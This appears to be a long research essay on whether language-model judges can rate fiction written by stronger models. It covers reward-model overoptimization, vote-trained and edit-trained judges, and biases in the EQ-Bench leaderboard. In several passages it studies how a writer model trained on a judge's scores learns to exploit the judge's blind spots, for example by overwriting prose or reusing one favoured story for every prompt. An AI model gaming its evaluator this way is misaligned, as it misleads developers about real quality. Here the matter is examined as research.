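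It is unclear how far this carries over to fiction. Krumdick and colleagues left out open-ended prompts, such as one for a travel blog about Hawaii, because these have many valid responses. A prompt for a story about a lighthouse keeper has no correct answer either, and a judge can compare two stories without knowing what the ideal one would be.

But a story can raise questions of its own, such as why a manual for a machine mentions feeding a gull. A judge that cannot answer them is much like GPT-4o grading an accounting problem it cannot solve. It has to rely on features that usually accompany quality, such as fluent sentences and a clear structure, which a strong writer supplies in every story. An experiment on fiction could borrow the second test from West and colleagues by asking the judge what purpose such details serve in each story, then comparing its verdicts on the stories it understood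 with its verdicts on the others.

If the problem does carry over to creative writing, giving the judge a reference answer may not solve it. A judge can check other solutions against an accountant's, but an excellent story about the keeper's memories is a poor standard for judging the manual. A bad reference can also make judgments worse. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the five judges' agreement with the experts was 0.46 without a reference and 0.21 with an answer that someone had edited to be wrong. An expert's interpretation of each story might be more useful than a reference story, but a training run produces far too many stories for experts to interpret.

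Model judges do perceive some literary quality. Moëll (2026), in *What is Good?*, had a DeepSeek model sort 30 texts into six tiers, from canonical literature to anonymous forum posts. It placed 79.3% of them correctly on average, compared with about 17% for guessing. In its written reasoning, the model consistently valued intention above correctness, which is a sensible standard for fiction. However, the tiers cover a very wide range, and the model may have recognised some of the famous texts. *Literary Language Mashup* (2026) found weaker agreement with human judges on very short fiction and short stories, below 0.66, where 1 is perfect agreement. It concludes that models can give a useful first impression of a text's editorial quality but cannot replace human judges. The highest quality a judge can perceive may therefore be well above that of forum posts but below that of a strong writer's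 best stories.

### How training magnifies a judge's errors

If a judge only missed subtle merits, training a writer on its scores would be disappointing but fairly safe. The second step of the argument is that the judge also sees merits where there are none. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) worked out equations for the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Their GPT-3-family models are now of historical interest, but researchers still build on the equations. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) calls the work its closest empirical predecessor.

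Collecting enough human verdicts would have been too expensive, so the team used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the reference evaluator. They trained smaller judges, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its verdicts on 90,000 pairs of responses. A 1.2-billion-parameter writer then responded to general instructions, few of which probably called for fiction. The team optimized its responses for a small judge's score, using either best-of-$n$ or reinforcement learning, and checked how the reference evaluator scored the results.

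They measured how far optimization had moved the writer by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting model. The divergence is zero when two models give every response the same probability, and it grows as their probabilities become more different. Let $d$ be its square root. Best-of-$n$ leaves the model unchanged, but the chosen responses follow a different distribution, whose divergence from the starting model is $\log n - (n-1)/n$. Choosing from 16 samples gives $d \approx 1.35$, and from 1,000 gives $d \approx 2.43$.

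As $d$ grew, the judge's score kept rising, while the reference evaluator's score rose and then fell. With the starting score set to zero, these formulas fitted the reference evaluator's scores:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ measures the benefit of following the judge, and $\beta$ measures the damage that builds up with distance. The team chose the first formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, then tested it up to $n = 60{,}000$. The second formula cannot hold very close to $d = 0$, where its slope would be infinite.

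The peak lies where the slope is zero. For best-of-$n$, the slope is $\alpha - 2\beta d$, which gives $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$. For reinforcement learning, it is $\alpha - \beta\log d - \beta$, which gives $\log d = \alpha/\beta - 1$. Substituting these distances into the formulas gives the largest possible gain for each method.

| Method | Distance at the peak | Gain at the peak | Distance at which the gain is gone |
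|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-$n$ | $\alpha/2\beta$ | $\alpha^2/4\beta$ | $\alpha/\beta$ |
| Reinforcement learning | $e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ | $\beta e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ | $e^{\alpha/\beta}$ |

The reference evaluator rates the starting model's ordinary responses above the optimized ones beyond the distance in the last column. Values of $d$ can't be compared between the two methods, because reinforcement learning moves the writer much further for the same improvement.

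Optimists and pessimists disagree about $\beta$ in the best-of-$n$ formula. In the optimistic calculation, selecting with a judge whose scores have correlation $r$ with quality raises quality by $r$ times the expected maximum of $n$ draws from a normal distribution. For any $n$ from 2 to 1,000, that maximum is about $1.3d$. The optimistic calculation is therefore roughly the formula above with $\alpha = 1.3r$ and $\beta = 0$, which has no peak.

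For the poor judge with $r = 0.3$, $\alpha$ is about 0.39. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the gain peaks at 0.38 standard deviations with about 120 samples, half of what the optimistic calculation gives for that number. If $\beta$ is only 0.05, the peak gain doubles to 0.76 but comes at about 11 million samples, more than anyone would draw. A weak judge can therefore be good enough if its errors are mild, but its static accuracy on ordinary stories may not show how mild they are.

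In the experiment, larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$. For reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ was nearly the same at every size, so the formula gives all the judges nearly the same gain at $d = 1$, where the logarithm is zero, and a larger judge is better only beyond that point. Reducing $\beta$ by a sixth, from $\alpha/2.5$ to $\alpha/3$, moves the peak from $d = 4.5$ to $d = 7.4$ and raises the peak gain by 37%. However, the formula still has a peak for any $\beta$ above zero.

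Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to responses unlike any the judge had learned from. If longer answers were always better in its training data, for example, the judge will reward length even where it no longer helps. In fiction, imagery might work the same way. A story with one striking image per page is probably better than a story with none, but a writer trained on this preference may put one in every clause. Random noise in the judge's scores is an unlikely cause of the decline. Gao and colleagues show that if quality and noise are independent and normally distributed, higher scores always mean higher expected quality, although the gain is smaller than the scores suggest.

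*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found a similar rise and fall in direct preference optimization, using GPT-4's verdicts as the measure of quality. The reinforcement learning formula fitted well, but a quadratic in $d$ fitted about equally well, so the decline is better established than its exact shape. Smaller models also relied more on simple features such as length, as we would expect if the pessimistic argument were right.

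One common safeguard is to penalise the writer for moving away from its starting model. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, this had much the same effect as stopping training early, and it did not measurably improve quality at a given distance from the starting model. Stopping early works only if someone can tell when quality has peaked, and the judge's score can't show this because it keeps rising after that point. In training on stories, Ye and Benton used a much stronger model to find the peak.

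Gao and colleagues also found evidence against the pessimistic view that stronger writers are better at finding a judge's errors. If that were so, a larger writer should overoptimize sooner. They compared writers of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, in one case with a judge of only 12 million. The larger writer started at a higher quality and gained less, but its quality peaked at almost the same distance, and the gap between the judge's score and the reference evaluator's was almost the same too. Optimization exposed the judge's errors to a similar extent with both writers. The researchers tried only two sizes, though, and warn that the pattern may not hold for models capable of deliberately manipulating a judge.

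### Nonsense that scores well

Christoph Heilig, a researcher at LMU Munich, found errors of this kind without training a writer. According to *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm*, a report by the news agency AFP in The Star, he began with three plain sentences about a man walking down a rainy street and seeing a surveillance camera. He then wrote increasingly far-fetched versions, the most extreme of which were ornate strings of words with almost no meaning. OpenAI's GPT models repeatedly rated the texts for literary quality out of 10 and consistently scored the nonsense higher.

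The tests covered models from GPT-5, released in August 2025, to GPT-5.4. The preference persisted when Heilig turned on their reasoning modes, in which a model works through a problem before it answers. It is unclear whether models after GPT-5.4 share the preference. The size of the effect is also unclear because The Star gives no scores. The plain version was three deliberately flat sentences, and ranking nonsense above them is a smaller mistake than ranking it above a good story.

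Even so, the result counts against the idea that a stronger judge will solve the problem, because these were among OpenAI's most capable models. They could surely have explained that the sentences made little sense if someone had asked. But when asked about literary quality, they apparently responded to the vocabulary rather than the meaning.

Heilig had published a similar experiment in August 2025. Afterwards he noticed that GPT called some of his test phrases a "literary experiment", which suggested that someone at OpenAI had modified the model to recognise them. Such a fix would do little to protect a training run, because the writer produces new phrases in every batch.

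Heilig's experiment leaves open whether a writer model would learn to produce nonsense. Reinforcement learning mostly proceeds by small changes, so the judge would have to score slightly overwritten prose above plain prose, and heavily overwritten prose higher still. Heilig warns that such preferences could pass from one generation of models to the next as companies use models to judge one another's work, and he reports seeing this in his tests.

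Henry Shevlin, of the University of Cambridge, told AFP that the effect may not be very different from human biases. Readers do admire prose they don't understand. But during training, the same judge can score a model's writing thousands of times without tiring of a trick as a reader would.

Some biases are much less dangerous in training. *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI* (2025) reports that model judges, like people, favour literary text they believe a person wrote. This bias could badly distort a comparison between human and AI authors. It matters less when every story comes from the same writer and carries the same label, because the writer cannot trigger the bias through the text and so gains no reward from it.

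### Whether perception can be trained

Someone who thinks weaker judges can supervise stronger writers can accept that a judge rewards only what it perceives, but deny that its perception depends on how well it writes. In work by Kaufman and colleagues, teachers and students rated stories much as professional writers did, which supports this view. The small trained judges in LitBench also support it.

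The idea goes back at least to David Hume's *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), which retells a story from *Don Quixote* about two men tasting a wine. One detects a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. Everyone laughs at them until the barrel is emptied and an old key on a leather strap is found at the bottom. Neither man needed to know how to make wine to notice these flavors. Hume thought that people develop this kind of perception through practice and comparison. *The Algorithmic Eye*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies his account to language models and suggests that a model fine-tuned to rank literature might come closer to the consensus of cultivated taste than any individual reader does.

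This reply works well against the claim that a judge must be able to write what it judges, but less well against the rest of the argument, because somebody has to supply the training examples. Teachers, editors and experienced readers can label many merits that a small model misses, and the model may learn to detect them. But they can't label differences they don't see, and a story contains nothing like the key in Hume's wine barrel, which confirmed what the tasters had detected.

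The examples also have to keep up with the writer. Gao and colleagues considered what would happen if developers retrained the judge on fresh verdicts at $k$ equal stages of training. Assuming that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same at each stage and that the distances add up, true quality at a total distance $d$ rises by

$$\beta d \log k$$

so four stages would add about $1.4\beta d$. They did not test this, and the formula must fail for very large $k$, since it promises unlimited improvement from ever more frequent retraining. For fiction, the fresh verdicts would also have to come from readers who can still tell the writer's current stories apart.

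Even good labels don't fully determine what a judge learns. Suppose readers on a forum tend to vote for stories with ambiguous endings because the writers who attempt them there are mostly skilled. One judge might learn from the votes to recognise ambiguity that the story has prepared, while another might learn to reward any unclear ending. Both could predict the forum's votes equally well. The difference would appear only when a writer trained on the second judge's scores began to produce vague endings that no one on the forum would have posted.

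## The case that a judge's training data matters more than its strength

A large model might detect everything in the lighthouse keeper's manual that an experienced reader would, including the loneliness in the line about the gull, and still pick the story about his memories because it was trained to favour openly expressed feeling. A much smaller model trained on the preferences of readers who like the manual might pick the manual, even though it detects less of what is there. If so, calling judges "weaker" or "stronger" is misleading, and it is more useful to ask whose preferences they have learned.

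A simple model separates ability from taste. Suppose that a story's quality, for some group of readers, is a weighted sum of independent features such as restraint, humour and surprise. A judge estimates the same features with some random error and gives them its own weights. Its correlation with the readers is then

$$r = a\cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the judge's weights and the readers', treated as vectors, and $a$ is the correlation the judge would have if its weights were the same as theirs. A capable judge with $a = 0.95$ but $\cos\theta = 0.4$ has a correlation of only 0.38. A less capable one with $a = 0.6$ and $\cos\theta = 0.9$ reaches 0.54. More strength mainly raises $a$, while training on readers' choices mainly shrinks $\theta$. The argument for training data is that judges of fiction differ mostly in $\theta$.

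### Learning from readers' votes

The main evidence comes from LitBench, in which Fein and colleagues used Reddit upvotes to decide which story in each pair was better. The test stories average about 550 words and date from 2023 or later. The training stories all date from before 2023, so the two sets don't overlap.

The researchers trained some judges to score each story separately and others to read both stories and answer A or B. They compared these judges with general chat models that weren't trained on the votes.

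| Judge | Trained on the votes | Agreement with the votes |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, scoring each story | yes | 78% |
| Qwen 7B, answering A or B | yes | 78% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | no | 73% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | no | 71% |
| GPT-4.1 | no | 70% |
| Gemma 3 12B | no | 66% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | no | 63% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | no | 60% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | no | 58% |

Among untrained judges, larger models generally did better. But training an 8-billion-parameter Llama on the votes added 20 points, while replacing it with the far more capable Claude 3.7 Sonnet added only 15. Among trained judges that answered A or B, models with 1 or 1.5 billion parameters were about as accurate as larger ones, as long as they gave their verdict without reasoning first. Models that small write poor stories, so their accuracy is unlikely to come from writing skill.

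The specialised judges may have since lost their lead over untrained ones, because current models are much more capable than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Fein and colleagues noted that the best general models were already approaching the accuracy of their specialised judges.

### Which data, and which model

The gain in LitBench depended on careful data selection. Fein and colleagues also trained a 1-billion-parameter judge on larger, more loosely filtered sets of 395,000 and 1.03 million pairs. Its accuracy levelled off at 65 to 70%, lower than with LitBench's 43,827 training pairs. Without the correction for length, the judge learned to strongly prefer the longer story in most cases.

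Training on general human preferences doesn't seem to teach a judge much about fiction. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested judges on 1,800 pairs of creative texts, matched for length and free of grammatical and factual errors. Standard reward models, which developers train mostly to recognise helpful and safe answers, agreed with human annotators on 52.7% of pairs. Chat models that weren't trained as judges did about as well, at 53.9%. Reward models that reason before giving a verdict did much better.

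Mixing stories into a general training set may not be enough either. In *EnGRICH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma 3 12B on 60,000 pairs covering code, mathematics, safety, general assistance and LitBench's stories. The model's agreement with the LitBench votes rose from 67.0% to 69.6% at best, well below the 78% that smaller models reached when trained on the stories alone. The two experiments also used different training methods, which may explain part of the gap.

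The underlying model still matters, however. In *StoryAlign*, Xia, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained two 8-billion-parameter judges on the same 100,000 or so pairs of stories. They tested each judge on picking the best of four stories in 1,133 cases, where guessing would succeed 25% of the time. Training raised the accuracy of the judge built on Qwen3 from 53.5% to 75.0%, ahead of GPT-4o at 66.3% and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 56.8%. The judge built on Llama 3.1 improved much more, from 24.3% to 61.4%, but still finished behind both the Qwen3 judge and GPT-4o.

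These scores probably overstate how good the trained judges are. In most test cases, four language models voted on which story was best, and people then checked the result. Language models also chose the winners in about half of the training pairs. The trained judges may therefore have learned some preferences that language models share but readers don't.

### Learning from professional edits

Votes can only rank the stories that people posted, and the better of two may still be bad, but an editor can make a better version. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025) used 1,282 paragraphs that language models drafted and professional writers then improved. The edited version counts as the better one, and each version has a quality score from 1 to 10.

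The team trained several judges on 1,000 of these examples. The most accurate used ModernBERT-Large, an encoder, which is a type of model that turns text into numbers and isn't designed to write stories. It did better than much larger Llama models, with 70 billion parameters, trained on the same edits, though the researchers adjusted only a small part of the Llamas' weights, which may have held them back. The encoder averaged 74.3% accuracy across five test sets. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, reached 64.3% without special training, and GPT-4o reached 40.9%.

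The average doesn't show the large differences between the test sets. Fein and colleagues later ran their best vote-trained judge on the same sets, so readers can compare the two kinds of training directly.

| Test set | Trained on edits | Trained on votes | o3, untrained | GPT-4o, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Mirror: human text against AI text | 99.8% | 50.2% | 67.7% | 7.5% |
| LAMP: AI drafts and professional edits of them | 72.6% | 47.8% | 41.4% | 37.8% |
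| Art or Artifice: long stories by people and AI | 80.6% | 47.2% | 85.4% | 56.2% |
| Style Mimic: award-winning authors against trained imitators | 67.3% | 66.8% | 67.5% | 47.7% |
| LM Arena: crowd votes on chatbot answers | 51.0% | 53.8% | 59.6% | 55.4% |

Much of the edit-trained judge's lead comes from recognising AI text. Pangram, a commercial detector that estimates only whether a machine wrote a text, averaged 65.0% on the five sets, slightly more than o3. Without Synthetic Mirror, the edit-trained judge's lead over o3 shrinks from 10 points to about 4. Another set, LAMP, comes from the same collection of edits as the judge's training examples. With both sets removed, o3 leads by an average of 70.8% to 66.3%.

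Even so, the LAMP results show a real fault in the untrained judges. Both scored below 50%, so they tended to prefer the paragraphs that professional writers considered worse. In the simple model, such a judge has a negative $\cos\theta$, and making it better at detecting the features it prefers would only make its choices worse. Training on a thousand edited paragraphs was enough to reverse the preference in a small model. Putting five examples in GPT-4o's prompt raised its average from 40.9% to 54.3%, although adding more did not improve it further.

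Chakrabarty and colleagues also tested their judge on writers much larger than itself. GPT-4o and Llama 70B drafted 100 responses, including fiction, non-fiction and marketing copy. Versions of the same models that had learned from the professional edits then produced 20 revisions of each draft, and the small judge chose one. Nine experienced writers ranked the chosen revision, a random revision and the first draft, without being limited to any one criterion. The average ranks were 1.58, 2.09 and 2.26, where 1 is best. The judge was more reliable when its scores for two texts were further apart. An individual writer agreed with it only 55% of the time when the scores differed by less than half a point, but 80% of the time when they differed by more than three.

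This is good evidence that a judge can improve the output of a writer it could not match. But the judge chose only once among 20 revisions, and the writers did not train on its scores, so they could not learn its mistakes.

The vote-trained judge agreed with forum readers on 78% of pairs but did no better than chance on most of the expert-labelled sets. The edit-trained judge also struggled when Xia and colleagues asked it to find the best of four stories, succeeding 24% of the time, about as often as guessing. These failures support the claim that training data determines what a judge is good at, but they also make the claim less useful in practice, because neither judge seems to have learned a general sense of good writing that it could apply to a new kind of text.

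### When the same model writes and judges

If taste comes from training data, a model's writing and its judging need not change together. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* tested whether training that makes a model write predictable stories also makes it prefer them. The study used two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr. Their developers published a copy of each model before post-training and after each stage of it, so the researchers could test every copy as both a writer and a judge.

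They measured predictability with another language model, the reader. For a story of $T$ tokens (words or pieces of words) $y_1,\dots,y_T$ written for a prompt $x$, the surprise score is

$$s = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

where $p$ is the probability the reader gives to each token before it appears. A low score means a predictable story. Including the prompt turned out to be important. Without it, a story that consisted of the single word "Silence" scored 6.2, about three times the usual figure, mainly because no reader can guess how an unknown text will begin.

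Each copy wrote 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts. Post-training made the stories more predictable. When scored by a model from the other family, OLMo-2's stories became 7 to 9% less surprising per token, and Zephyr's 24 to 25% less.

The second finding was that the judges' preference for predictable stories barely changed with training. Each copy compared 200 pairs of stories by the other family, and the researchers estimated how its choices depended on the difference in surprise, with length held fixed. When the judges were asked which story was better, no trained judge's estimated preference for the more predictable one grew by as much as one percentage point. The experiment used only ten prompts, so it could not rule out growth of about 5 points on the pairs that differed most in surprise.

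So we can't safely infer a model's taste from its writing. But the result only partly supports the argument for training data, because a good deal of training barely changed this preference. Perhaps little of that training involved stories. The two stories in each pair also came from different stages of training, so it is hard to separate a preference for predictable writing from a preference for writing by better-trained models.

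The third finding was that training changed how the judges responded to the word "creative". As a competence check, the researchers asked them to choose between a story and the same words in random order. Both base models usually picked the real story as "more creative", OLMo-2 95% of the time and Zephyr 88%. None of the trained copies did so reliably. OLMo-2's trained copies picked the real story only 47 or 48% of the time, mostly because they kept answering A regardless of the order of the texts. Zephyr's copy from the first stage of training picked the scrambled text 87% of the time. When asked which text was "better", every copy chose the real story at least 88% of the time.

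The researchers suggest that this Zephyr model treated "creative" as meaning "unusual", and scrambled prose is very unusual. The model didn't fail as obviously on real stories, but a model being trained to write might produce stranger text than any in the test. The result also shows that changing a single word in a judge's instructions can greatly change its judgments. A comparison between a large judge and a small one may therefore partly measure how well the wording of the question suits each model.

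Even with the better wording, no copy reliably detected when a story answered a different prompt. They picked the story that fitted the prompt only 50 to 70% of the time. This is a serious weakness in a judge used for training, because a writer could earn a high reward by producing the same well-liked story for every prompt.

### Popularity and quality

One objection is that forum votes measure popularity more than quality. *The Language of Approval* (2025), which studies what earns positive feedback on Reddit, treats a post's score as a sign of the community's approval rather than a guarantee of quality. Fein and colleagues acknowledge that social dynamics, humour, the time of posting and an author's reputation can affect the vote count. If the objection holds, their trained judges may have beaten Claude 3.7 Sonnet merely by learning the forum's preferences.

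To give the untrained judges a fair chance, the researchers wrote several prompts and kept the most accurate one for each model family. Some of the prompts told the judge to predict which story would get more upvotes on Reddit. But describing what Reddit users like in a prompt is a poor substitute for training on more than 40,000 examples.

To learn which qualities win votes, they also used a small neural network to find 32 features that distinguish winning stories from losing ones, and had a language model describe them. Predictions based on these features alone matched the votes for 61.2% of new pairs. Detailed inner thoughts, witty dialogue and references to the story being a story raised the chance of winning. Long passages of world-building and a sustained focus on a first-person narrator lowered it.

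These are properties of the writing, so the votes measure more than timing and fame, but these properties may not amount to quality. The preference for inner thoughts would favor the lighthouse keeper's memories, and a preference for playful form might favor the manual. Most experienced readers would choose the manual, but largely for other reasons.

Labels from other readers would reflect different preferences. *The Reader is the Metric* modelled the choices of 101 readers using 17 measurable features of the texts, and the readers fell into two groups. One, mostly non-experts, gave more weight to readability and rich vocabulary. The other, mostly experts, cared more about how themes develop, variety of expression and the emotional course of the story. A judge trained on labels from both groups may learn weights between the two and represent neither group well.

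If judges trained on votes learn what is popular, that is a good reason to distrust those judges, but it also supports the view that training data shapes taste. Someone who wants a judge with different taste would then have to collect different labels, and would have to choose whose labels to collect even with a larger model.

### Beyond the training texts

A second objection, which is harder to answer, is that a judge may learn to rank the texts in its training data well and still be no use for judging better ones. LitBench, for instance, contains only stories that people posted on a forum.

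Chakrabarty and colleagues ran into this limit with a judge trained only on AI drafts and edited versions of them. They concede that it "doesn't fully know how to reward higher-quality human writing". They added to the training data 100 paragraphs by five award-winning authors, each scored 10, and 80 by trained writers published in literary magazines, each scored 7.5. The retrained judge gave award-winning authors, most of whom were not among those five, a median of 8.9. Language models working from short prompts got medians of 4.8 to 6.6.

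Training on a small amount of better prose can apparently extend a judge's range. But every example with a high score was by a person, so the judge could have produced much the same ranking by recognising human text. Trained student writers working from detailed prompts had a median score of 8.6, barely below that of the award-winning authors, so the judge separated people from models much more clearly than it separated great writers from good ones.

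Recognising AI text may also stop being useful as the models that write it change. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Pangram identified 97% of texts by ordinary prompted models as AI-written, but only 3% of texts by models trained on a single author's books. Readers still had preferences between this second group of texts and human ones, so the texts still differed in quality. A judge that had mostly learned to penalise the usual signs of AI writing would have had little basis for judging those differences.

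Fein and colleagues tested their vote-trained, 8-billion-parameter judge by having it rank stories by GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which produced 64 stories for each of 40 prompts. Then 46 online workers compared the highest-ranked story for each prompt with the lowest-ranked, and chose the highest-ranked 56.4% of the time.

That is better than chance, but the test was easy. If scores and quality follow the normal distribution used earlier for best-of-$n$, the best and worst of 64 stories lie about 4.7 standard deviations apart on the judge's scale. Even a poor judge with $r = 0.3$ would then have been right about 85% of the time. A rate of 56.4% corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.05 between the judge's scores and an individual worker's taste.

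Disagreement among the workers probably explains some of the shortfall. The general readers in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* agreed with one another so rarely that even a judge that always picked the majority's choice would have matched an individual reader at most about two-thirds of the time. If LitBench's workers were similar, the judge could not have scored high. Still, the judge agreed with forum votes on 78% of pairs, and it lost most of its advantage over guessing on stories by models that are now well behind the best.

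Xia and colleagues had more success with judges whose training data included stories written by models. Llama 70B wrote 16 stories for each of about 100 prompts, and people ranked them. The 8-billion-parameter judges and other reward models were then used to pick the best story for each prompt. The judges' pick was worse than the other reward model's in fewer than 30% of cases. So a judge may be able to evaluate a larger model's prose if it was trained on similar prose.

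No one knows what guides a trained judge once the stories no longer resemble its training examples. Raychev and colleagues suggest that it may fall back on the preferences its underlying model had before training. One could test this by comparing the verdicts of a trained judge and its untrained original on human stories, then on stories from early and late in a writer's training. If the verdicts grow more alike as the writer's training progresses, what the judge learned from readers is having less effect on its verdicts.

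## Whether a fixed judge can still rank writers that have passed it

Public leaderboards usually keep the same judge for months or years while better writers arrive, because a new judge would make the old ratings hard to compare with the new ones. If the judge has a ceiling, a level of writing above which it can no longer tell better from worse, the best writers will eventually pass it. The judge will still give verdicts as before, so any sign of the ceiling would have to be found in the ratings.

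### How a ceiling shows in the numbers

When a judge that scores each text separately can no longer rank writers, its scores usually bunch near the top of the scale. Fronset's *A Three-Way Tie for Best Long-Form Writer. Let Price Decide* (2026) gives a recent example from analytical writing. Three models scored 9.22, 9.19 and 9.10 out of 10, with margins of error between 0.13 and 0.21. In 69 direct comparisons, the top two answers were within half a point of each other 88% of the time and exactly level about a quarter of the time. Fronset calls this a tie and advises choosing by price.

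The three models may be equally good at the task, but the same scores could also come from a judge that can't detect the remaining differences, or from a test too easy to reveal any. The test probably mattered a great deal in a comparison by LMSYS (2024), the research group behind the voting site Chatbot Arena. On MT-bench, an early benchmark for chatbots, only 22.6% of the pairs among 20 leading models had 95% confidence intervals that did not overlap. On a newer benchmark with more and harder prompts, 87.4% did. Language models judged both benchmarks. MT-bench's ranking also correlated at 0.91 with the ranking from human votes, so overlapping intervals don't mean that a ranking is wrong.

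Pairwise ratings have no maximum to bunch under, but a judge's mistakes still push them together. Suppose one writer is 200 Elo points better than another, so that its story is the better one in $p = 76\%$ of pairs. The judge reports the true winner with probability $q$ and the loser otherwise. The better writer's share of the verdicts is then

$$p' = qp + (1-q)(1-p) = \tfrac{1}{2} + (2q-1)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

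With $q = 0.7$, this comes to 0.7 × 0.76 + 0.3 × 0.24, or about 60%, which is a lead of only 73 points. The table gives the same calculation for other judges. The last column shows roughly how many independent comparisons are needed for a lead of that size to be statistically significant at the 95% level.

| How often the judge reports the true winner | Better writer's share of verdicts | Apparent lead in Elo points | Comparisons needed |
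|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 76% | 200 | 14 |
| 90% | 71% | 154 | 22 |
| 80% | 66% | 112 | 40 |
| 70% | 60% | 73 | 90 |
| 60% | 55% | 36 | 360 |
| 55% | 53% | 18 | 1,400 |

If the judge is accurate on weak writers and close to guessing on strong ones, the measured gaps between the strongest writers shrink while those between weaker writers stay the same. More comparisons can partly make up for this, since even a judge that is right 55% of the time will identify the better writer given enough of them.

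A judge's consistent preferences distort rankings more than random errors do. Suppose the judge recognises the better story in a share $s$ of pairs and otherwise picks the more ornate one. Writer A has the better story in 76% of pairs but the more ornate one in only 20%, and the two properties are unrelated. A then wins a share $0.76s + 0.20(1-s)$ of the verdicts. If the judge recognises the better story in 80% of pairs, A wins 65% of the time and ranks first. At 50%, A wins 48% and ranks just behind the other writer. At 20%, A wins 31%, and the worse writer leads by 137 Elo points.

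That leaderboard would look normal, with well-spread ratings, and further comparisons would narrow the confidence intervals around the wrong order. So checking whether ratings bunch together is a poor test for a judge's ceiling in pairwise rankings, and a large lead at the top is only weak evidence that the judge can still rank the writers correctly.

### EQ-Bench's creative-writing leaderboard

EQ-Bench's author replaced the second version of its creative-writing test because the judge could no longer tell apart the models near the top, according to the About page quoted in *Creative Writing v3ってなんだ?*, an article on the Japanese programming site Qiita. In the third version, each model writes three stories for each of 32 prompts, 96 in all. The prompts call for things that language models do badly: humour, romance, keeping track of where people and objects are, and unusual narrators such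 as animals or inanimate things. The author says the prompts are meant to expose weaknesses, which gives the judge bigger differences to detect.

This lowers the writers' performance without raising the judge's ceiling. It is a sensible fix while the writers still have weaknesses that the judge can see. But a test built this way mostly ranks writers by how seldom they fail, and the two lighthouse stories don't differ in that respect, since neither contains a failed joke or a character in two places at once. The manual is better because of something it adds.

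The judge first scores each story alone against a list of criteria, which gives each writer a provisional rating. It then compares stories by writers with similar ratings. For each of nine criteria, including originality, coherence and avoiding clichés, it names a winner and marks the margin with one to five plus signs. A rating system called Glicko-2 then combines the verdicts, taking the margins into account, according to Codesota's *EQ-Bench Creative Writing Benchmark v3*.

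EQ-Bench rescales the ratings so that DeepSeek-R1 always has 1500 points and a small model, ministral-3b, always has 200. Fixing two ratings sets the size of a point as well as the position of the scale, so a 200-point lead on this leaderboard does not necessarily mean winning 76% of comparisons. Because those two models stay 1,300 points apart, the gaps between other models can be compared over time. If the gaps shrink with each new generation of writers, either the writers are becoming more alike or the judge is becoming less able to tell them apart.

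The leaderboard's judge is Claude Sonnet 4 according to the Qiita article, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet according to Codesota. Anthropic released both models in the first half of 2025. According to EVY, which sells writing software, Claude Opus 4.7 led in April 2026 with 2216 points, followed by GPT-5.5 with 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 1991. Newer models have come out since, so the order has probably changed. All three leaders are newer than both possible judges and more capable in general, though not necessarily better at fiction.

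A judge guessing at random would not produce a 192-point gap between first and second place. Someone who thinks judging is easier than writing could reasonably take the gap as a sign that the judge still sees differences well above its own level. The gap could also come from the judge's habits, as with the ornate stories. Anthropic made both the judge and two of the top three models, and EQ-Bench's author warns that the scores don't correct for a judge's possible preference for its own writing. That preference might be partly deserved if Anthropic's models do write better, which an outside reader would have to decide.

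The author lists other biases that the test doesn't control for. The judge may favour cheerful or dark stories, though nobody has measured which. It marks erotic material harshly and has other biases about style and content. It may also score the stock phrases that language models overuse higher, which would favour writers that resemble it.

Some of the controls have drawbacks. To stop longer stories from winning by length, EQ-Bench cuts them off at 4,000 characters, around 700 words. The judge therefore never reads a longer story's last scene, even if it echoes the first. Two of the nine criteria penalise showy vocabulary and needless metaphor, but an ornate story can still win on the other seven.

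### Expert writers and the same judge

Surge AI argues that this does happen. It reports that EQ-Bench's scoring agreed with expert writers as little as 43% of the time, which would be worse than chance. If that figure held for every pair of writers, a writer whom the experts put 200 points ahead would come out about 25 points behind on EQ-Bench.

There are good reasons for caution about the 43% figure. Surge sells human evaluation, so it benefits when automatic judges look bad. It doesn't say how many comparisons it made or how it chose them, and 43% may be the lowest of several results, since Surge writes "as little as". If it made 100 comparisons, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 33% to 53%. Surge identifies the judge as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the same model that agreed with the LitBench forum votes on 73% of pairs. The drop from 73% to 43%, if real, could be due to stronger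 writers, different readers or a different kind of prompt.

One of Surge's examples is more informative than the percentage. The prompt asked for a short story about moving from high school to college, in the style of the novelist Rita Mae Brown. The model then ranked second on EQ-Bench wrote one response, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote the other. Several expert writers unanimously preferred Gemini's. One writer complained that the other story had four metaphors in its first five sentences and ended years after college, when the character had a law degree and an ex-wife.

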